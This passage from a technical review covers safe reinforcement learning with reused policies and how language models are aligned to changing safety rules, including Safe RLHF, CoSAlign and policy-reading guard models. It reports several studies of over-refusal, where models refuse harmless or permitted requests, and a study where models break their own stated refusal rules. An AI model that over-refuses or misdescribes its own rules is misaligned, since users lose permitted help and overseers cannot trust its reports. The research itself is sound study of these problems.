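SRATRL's crash rate was 1.3%, 75% lower than the 5.3% of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard learner with a Lagrange multiplier. With recorded traffic, the reduction was 40%, and SRATRL crashed almost as often as the fine-tuned teacher.

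These figures measure how safe the finished policy is, not how many crashes occurred while training it. Huang and colleagues also report a low crash rate during training, but they do not formally guarantee that the learner satisfies the constraint.

Their results are more favorable to fine-tuning than SaGui's. The teacher had trained with SAC, so SAC-Lagrangian is probably the closest comparison, and the fine-tuned teacher had less than half of SAC-Lagrangian's cost and crash rate. Its cost was relatively high during training, however. The two sets of results are compatible, because a policy that starts from an old one can end up safer and still violate the constraint while it learns.

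The teacher was also safe in the new task. In medium traffic, it crashed in 1% of runs when driving alone, while the untrained student crashed in 75%. But the teacher was slow and earned a reward of only 30.4, compared with 47.3 for the final student. SRATRL therefore tests a cautious teacher, even though its method doesn't formally require one.

Teacher intervention alone did not produce a safe student. When Huang and colleagues removed SRATRL's other components and kept only a fixed intervention rule, the final policy crashed in 34% to 39% of runs. One possible reason is that a student gets too little practice at avoiding danger on its own if the teacher often intervenes.

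The four methods differ mainly in what they require of the old policy:

| Method | Must the old policy satisfy the new constraint? | Who acts during learning? | Does the constraint hold during learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPACE | No | The learner | Not always |
| SaGui | Yes | The learner until a cost occurs, then the guide | Yes, in three simulated environments |
| SOOPER | Yes, under all plausible dynamics | The learner until the predicted total cost reaches the limit, then the old policy | Yes on average, with a high-probability guarantee |
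| SRATRL | No, but the tested teacher rarely crashed | The learner until a step is too costly, then the teacher | No guarantee, but few crashes in the tests |

The methods that satisfied the constraint throughout learning all had a safe policy to fall back on. None of these experiments shows a learner satisfying the new constraint throughout learning when its only old policy violates it.

### Remembering a task but not its constraint

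A policy that continues to learn after reuse can also lose its earlier safe behaviour. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, warns that reducing how much a policy forgets of its old task does not reliably preserve safety. It adds that stronger penalties on cost can make a robot less successful at its task.

Both findings come from *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026). Two of its three benchmarks use a simulated running robot, either a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant". The robot loses and regains legs every million steps and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit. In the third, a robot arm repeatedly closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, in that order. A coffee mug stands in its way, and the cost at each step is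 the mug's tilt in degrees.

They tested EWC, the penalty on parameter changes that Anisimov and colleagues compared with SafeAdapt. They also tested Safe EWC, a version that subtracts five times the cost from the reward. The table shows averages over five seeds. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, divided by the robot's earlier gain on that task, so lower is better.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting / cost | Ant: forgetting / cost | Arm: forgetting / cost | Arm: success |
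|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignores cost | 0.242 / 7,368 | 0.022 / 9,181 | 0.440 / 112,210 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC, ignores cost | 0.242 / 6,423 | 0.008 / 11,062 | 0.366 / 130,253 | 88% |
| CPO | 0.588 / 496 | 0.303 / 886 | 0.560 / 68,818 | 85% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.284 / 831 | 0.001 / 1,010 | 0.025 / 55,758 | 12% |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 / 393 | 0.051 / 312 | 0.070 / 25,014 | 14% |

EWC forgot less than CPO in all three benchmarks, but its cost was about twice CPO's with the arm and more than 12 times CPO's with the running robots. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier study that introduced Safe EWC, found the same contrast.

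This makes sense because plain EWC doesn't use the cost signal. It preserves the behavior that earned reward, which for the running robots is running fast. In these two benchmarks, forgetting how to run usually makes a robot safer.

Coursey and colleagues describe a basic tension between avoiding forgetting and staying safe, but their results give it mixed support. With the ant, PPO-Lagrangian had a low safety cost and forgot the least of any method. With the cheetah, EWC forgot at least as much as plain PPO. With the arm, safety costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the difference between EWC and plain PPO may be due to chance.

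The evidence that a cost penalty can ruin performance is clearer. Safe EWC had the lowest cost with both running robots, but with the arm it succeeded only 14% of the time. A tipped-over mug reduces the reward by 450 at every step, so the arm may earn more reward by avoiding the mug than by attempting the task. Safe EWC's low forgetting score with the arm means little, because it had not learned much to forget.

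The study by Coursey and colleagues does not show whether EWC can preserve a constraint that a policy has already learned, because it does not compare Safe EWC with a learner that has the same cost penalty but no protection against forgetting. SafeAdapt's experiments test this more directly, and in them EWC only partly preserved the old safety rule.

Zhou and colleagues combine a penalty on parameter changes with safe reinforcement learning. In robot experiments, their method reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control.

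They also point out that evidence of a policy's safety may not hold when the policy is reused. A guarantee like SaGui's depends on matching the new observations to the old ones, and a new image-processing network can break that match. The risk also adds up each time engineers adapt a policy. If each of ten rounds has up to a 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 10%.

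### Two experiments that would settle the questions

To test whether a violating policy helps, researchers would need old policies that earn the same reward but have different costs under the new constraint. They could give each policy to the same constrained learner, as a guide in some runs and as a starting point in others. They would also train a learner with no old policy and one with an unskilled guide. The tests should include both new limits and new cost functions, with many more than five runs of each.

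The main result would be the number of violations before the learner first meets the limit and the number before it reaches a set reward. If researchers had to train the old policy specially, they should also count the violations from that training. A violating policy helps if the learner that uses it reaches both points with fewer violations than the learner without one. Comparing old policies with equal reward but different costs would then show how much a high cost reduces that benefit.

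The second experiment would test whether a learner can use a violating policy without breaking the constraint itself. It would need two old policies: one that is skilled but violates the new constraint, and one that is safe but unskilled, such as a policy that brings the robot to a controlled stop. Researchers would compare three learners:

- SOOPER with only the safe policy as its fallback.
- SOOPER with the same fallback and the skilled policy as a guide.
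- SPACE with only the skilled policy.

If the second learner improves faster than the first and stays within the limit, engineers can use a dangerous policy's skill without its violations. Otherwise, the safe policy alone is the better choice. Comparing the second learner with SPACE would show how many violations the fallback prevents.

Researchers would have to record the cost of every run, including runs where the fallback takes over. For a rule that must hold in each run, they would also need far more runs than most of these studies used. It takes about 3,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in a thousand breaks the rule.

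## Language models reused under different safety rules

A language model is a policy in the same sense as a robot's controller. The state is the text so far, an action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers often treat the whole reply y as one action, so the state is the prompt x and each run lasts a single step.

For language models, the constraints are rules about what a reply may contain. A provider trains a model to follow its own rules, and other organisations then use the model under theirs. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) notes that the providers' principles are typically vague and outside the organisations' control. It also lists over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, as a pitfall.

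*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of models refusing too much and too little. Its rules for a public prosecutor allowed discussion of bias in how offenders choose victims, but Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has general-purpose safety training, refused to discuss why the targets in a case were all male students of colour. Its rules for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions excluded alcohol, but a related model with only supervised fine-tuning wrote about a bar serving beer and wine. General safety training might not have prevented this, since ordinary safety rules allow stories about bars.

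### A new limit changes one number

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of replies. The provider's existing model serves as the old policy, here called the reference model π_ref. Training maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. With a cost limit h, the problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ h.

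For a given multiplier λ, the learner maximises the average of r − λc − β log(π/π_ref) for each prompt. The solution is

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange the formula to get r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the objective leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give this result for any number of constraints. They also show that π_λ solves the constrained problem when λ is chosen correctly, if some policy stays strictly within every limit.

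A new limit changes only λ, since r, c, β and π_ref stay the same. Unlike in the warehouse robot's problem, each λ determines a single policy, because the KL penalty breaks ties between equally good policies. A new cost function changes c, so the old scores no longer apply.

Suppose a prompt has two possible replies with equal reward, and the reference model gives the acceptable one a probability of 0.01. Let Δc be the extra cost of the unacceptable reply. The rewards cancel, and the odds of the acceptable reply become (0.01/0.99) exp(λΔc/β). A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the exponential must equal 891 and λΔc/β must be about 6.8. The divergence from the reference model is then

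0.9 log(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8.

| Probability of the acceptable reply | λΔc/β needed | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | No finite value | 4.6 |

No finite λ produces a model that never gives the unacceptable reply, even though such a model is only slightly further from the reference than one that gives it 1% of the time. If the reference model gives the acceptable reply zero probability, no value of λ can raise it. Language models normally give every reply some probability, though it may be tiny. Each time the acceptable reply becomes ten times rarer under the reference model, λΔc/β has to rise by about 2.3 to compensate.

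Over-refusal is harder to correct by changing λ. Suppose the new rules permit a useful reply that the reference model gives 1% of the time, and the model refuses otherwise. If the new rules penalize neither reply, λ has no effect, so dropping the old rule doesn't by itself remove the model's tendency to refuse. The useful reply reaches a probability of 0.9 only if its reward exceeds that of refusing by at least 6.8β.

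### Learning the cost from people

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined RLHF with constrained methods from control. They started with a version of Alpaca-7B that followed instructions but often gave harmful replies. Crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness and, separately, for harm. They marked a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai's team trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons and safety labels. The cost model was trained to give harmful replies a positive score and harmless ones a negative score.

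Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost and adjusted λ, the weight on cost, during training. Harmless replies have negative costs, so the average can meet a limit of zero even when some replies are harmful.

Over three rounds of training, the share of replies that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses, so the improvement probably came from the new training data as well as the constraint.

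Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none worked as well as the adjustable multiplier. In theory, a fixed weight is enough if it equals the optimal λ. Their result therefore shows that a good weight is hard to guess, but not that the weight has to keep changing.

A learned cost is also less reliable than the costs in most control tasks, such as collisions, which a simulator can count exactly. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost model identified the more harmful of two replies 74% to 76% of the time, and correctly classed 85% to 96% of replies as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers' agreement rate on safety was about 67%, so some of these errors reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. If a harmful reply earns a high reward and the cost model misses the harm, training makes that reply more common while the measured cost stays within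 the limit.

### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues avoid adjusting λ during training by calculating it first. In the notation used here, they minimise

D(λ) = β E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − h))/β)]

over λ ≥ 0. This function is convex. If the constraint matters, its lowest point is where the expected cost of π_λ equals h. Every expectation in the formula uses replies from the reference model, so engineers can estimate it without training a new one.

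In their main experiment, they had the Alpaca model generate 128 replies to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the replies with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. After finding λ, they trained the model once on pairs of replies. They can reuse the scores to find λ for another limit, but each new λ requires another training run, which took about 15 hours on one GPU for a seven-billion-parameter model. They estimate that Safe RLHF would take 40 to 60 hours.

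Huang and colleagues trained models with eight values of λ and compared the predicted improvement in safety with the measured one. In six cases, the prediction fell within the measurement's 95% confidence interval. At λ = 0.75, for example, the predicted improvement was 2.82 and the interval was 2.49 to 3.07. In the other two cases, the measured improvement was slightly larger than predicted. This is good evidence that the calculation can meet a chosen limit on the learned cost. But the same cost model produced both the predictions and the measurements, so their agreement doesn't show that the cost model measures harm accurately.

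The method also needs enough sampled replies. Huang and colleagues found that λ tended to be too high with fewer than about 100 replies per prompt, especially under strict limits. In the two-reply example, a sample of 128 would contain no acceptable reply about 28% of the time, and the estimate would then give the acceptable reply zero probability.

They prove that errors in the cost model cause an overshoot at most proportional to the size of the errors. But they measure the errors on replies from the reference model, so a reply that model rarely gives has little effect on the measured error, even if training later makes it common.

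Later methods try to avoid retraining the model for each safety limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) keeps the base model frozen and sets the balance between reward and cost as the model generates text. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) adds small networks whose influence engineers can adjust during use. Both make it easier to change how strongly a model avoids harm, but a new rule also changes what counts as harm.

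### Relearning a rule after it changes

One way to handle a new rule is to learn it from examples. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, tested this in a five-by-five grid of rooms. The agent receives its position as a sentence and must reach the opposite corner without entering a danger zone. After 100 rounds of training, a second danger zone appears.

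The agent learns the constraint from example routes that avoid the danger zones and others that enter them. After the layout changes, training continues with examples that match the new layout, so the experiment tests relearning rather than zero-shot adaptation. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal safely and the average number of violations per run, over ten trials.

| Agent and constraint | Before: safe success / violations | After: safe success / violations |
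|---|---|---|
| Simple table, learned | 20.5% / 0.83 | 23.1% / 1.52 |
| Simple table, hand-coded | 21.4% / 1.10 | 21.2% / 1.86 |
| Simple table, none | 16.1% / 1.76 | 18.9% / 2.59 |
| DistilBERT, learned | 20.0% / 0.00 | 20.0% / 0.00 |
| DistilBERT, hand-coded | 90.0% / 0.08 | 90.0% / 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, none | 29.6% / 1.34 | 28.9% / 2.18 |

In the first three rows, the agent stores a separate value for each room and direction, so no language model is involved. The learned constraint led to fewer violations than using no constraint, but violations still rose by more than 80% after the change. Its advantage over the hand-coded constraint is too small to be convincing with ten trials.

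Chua and colleagues emphasise that DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations with the learned constraint. But it reached the goal in only 20% of runs, compared with 90% for the hand-coded version. The reported standard deviation of 0.4 would result if two trials always succeeded and eight never did. An agent that never goes near the danger zones also has no violations, so this result may reflect the same excessive caution that Mani and colleagues found in their simulated robot hand.

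### Putting the rules in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues train a model to follow whatever safety rules appear in its system prompt, the instructions that an organisation places before a user's request. The model is the counterpart of a control policy that takes its cost limit as an input. An organisation can change the rules without retraining the model, but the provider reviews them first, and ordinary users can't edit them.

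CoSAlign uses eight categories of risk, such as violence and invasion of privacy. A set of rules can allow any combination of them, which gives 256 possibilities, and ten templates turn each combination into text. The training data contain 122,000 pairs of replies to requests under different rules. The scoring gives a small penalty for including content from a permitted category, a larger one for failing to address the request, and the largest for including forbidden content. The model therefore learns that refusing is better than breaking a rule but worse than giving a permitted answer.

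Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of training to test rules about unfamiliar risks. The table shows the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged helpful and within the rules, followed by the percentage it judged helpful but against them. Most of the rest were refusals or otherwise unhelpful.

| Model and method | Familiar rules | Unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, rules in prompt | 23.7% / 2.0% | 14.7% / 2.9% |
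| Llama Instruct, rules and five examples in prompt | 28.6% / 1.8% | 20.2% / 3.0% |
| Llama Instruct, CoSAlign | 52.0% / 5.2% | 42.8% / 8.0% |
| Llama SFT, rules in prompt | 38.3% / 17.9% | 28.5% / 14.8% |
| Llama SFT, CoSAlign | 47.6% / 6.0% | 35.7% / 5.4% |

Under unfamiliar rules, CoSAlign nearly tripled both the number of helpful replies from Llama Instruct that followed the rules and the number that broke them. About one helpful reply in six broke the rules both before and after training, so the model became much less reluctant to answer but no more reliable at following the rules. Llama SFT, the model with only supervised fine-tuning, had broken the rules more often, and CoSAlign increased its helpful replies that followed the rules and reduced those that broke them.

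People also judged replies to 200 prompts that specialists had written for five realistic organisations. CoSAlign's replies were helpful and within the rules 77% of the time, and broke the rules 8% of the time. Violations were most common when only part of a request was allowed. This case is difficult for rules written in words because the model has to separate the permitted part from the rest instead of answering or refusing the whole request.

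Putting rules in the prompt without special training can also make a model too cautious. In *PolicyAlign* (2026), this lowered a small Llama model's average harm score from 19.3 to 8.2, but its score on XSTest, which checks for refusals of harmless requests, fell from 92.0 to 68.8. A version trained on the policy with reinforcement learning did better than the prompted model on both measures, scoring 5.6 for harm and 79.4 on XSTest.

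### Checking replies against a written policy

Organisations can also leave the language model unchanged and use a separate model, called a guard, to check its replies. A conventional guard learns from labelled examples and never receives the rules, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two guards that take a written policy and a text as input, then reason about whether the text complies. With a similar internal tool, OpenAI starts with strict policies when it releases a model and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

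OpenAI tested the guards with several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger guard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a score of 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. OpenAI also found that guards trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. A written policy is therefore most useful when the rules change faster than developers can collect examples.

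Later guards do much better on policies like those used to develop them than on others. *AdaGuard* (2026) accepts policies of 1 to 100 rules. Its four-billion-parameter version was 89.3% accurate on its own test set but 71.8% on DynaBench, a test from *DynaGuard* (2025) that uses user-written rules. In *UniGuard* (2026), training a small guard on written policies raised its score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark from the same domain but had little effect on two others.

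Differences between benchmarks explain some of these gaps. *CourtGuard* (2026) points out that each safety dataset defines harm in its own way, and its researchers had to reverse some labels to match the policy they were testing. Reversing a label changes the cost function. A guard can therefore fail a benchmark either because it misread the policy or because the labels follow a different one.

A guard also can't replace the bad replies it blocks with good ones. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, using the evaluator itself as a filter removed every violation by Llama SFT under familiar rules. The share of helpful, permitted replies stayed at 38.3%, while training with CoSAlign raised it to 47.6%. A filter can therefore correct a model that refuses too little, but fixing one that refuses too much requires changing the model or its instructions.

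When agents use software tools, engineers can sometimes check directly whether an action broke a safety rule. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) run each tool call in a test environment and use the recorded outcome to help decide whether the call broke the safety policy. They trained a guard on such examples and tested it on 254 separate scenarios. Compared with only putting the policy in the agent's prompt, the guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer harmless requests. Checking outcomes this way makes the problem more like a control task, where violations can be measured directly in the environment.

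Large organisations may have many policies, and the guard has to apply the right one. In *RePolicy* (2026), the guard chooses a policy from short descriptions and then receives its full text. This keeps the input short, but if the guard chooses wrongly, it judges the agent's behaviour under the wrong policy.

### Stricter wording is not a lower limit

A policy that meets the lower of two numerical limits on the same cost also meets the higher one, so engineers know which limit is stricter. Written rules don't have this property unless the model applies them consistently.

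Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, asked a language model to write versions of each rule that banned progressively more kinds of content. A classifier did not always flag more replies under the stricter versions, partly because the rewritten rules did not always ban what they were meant to. They therefore kept a pair of versions only if they could be 95% confident that more than 95% of the replies flagged under the looser version were also flagged under the stricter one. A manual check of 100 of the pairs they kept agreed with the intended order in only 85% of cases.

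They used these pairs to train a reward model that takes written rules as input and scores a reply by how seriously it breaks them. This score can serve as the cost c in the formula for π_λ, so editing the rules changes the cost function without new human labels, though the language model still has to train on the new scores. The reward model's F1 score, which combines missed violations and false alarms, was 94.6% on Zhang and colleagues' 200 prompts but 75.8% on DynaBench, so it measures cost less reliably for some rules than for others.

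Models can also behave differently under the same rule. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models each stated that they would always refuse to give advice on poisoning animals. On a set of requests that included paraphrases, their scores for consistency with that rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. A model's description of its rules therefore cannot replace testing its replies under the new deployment's rules.
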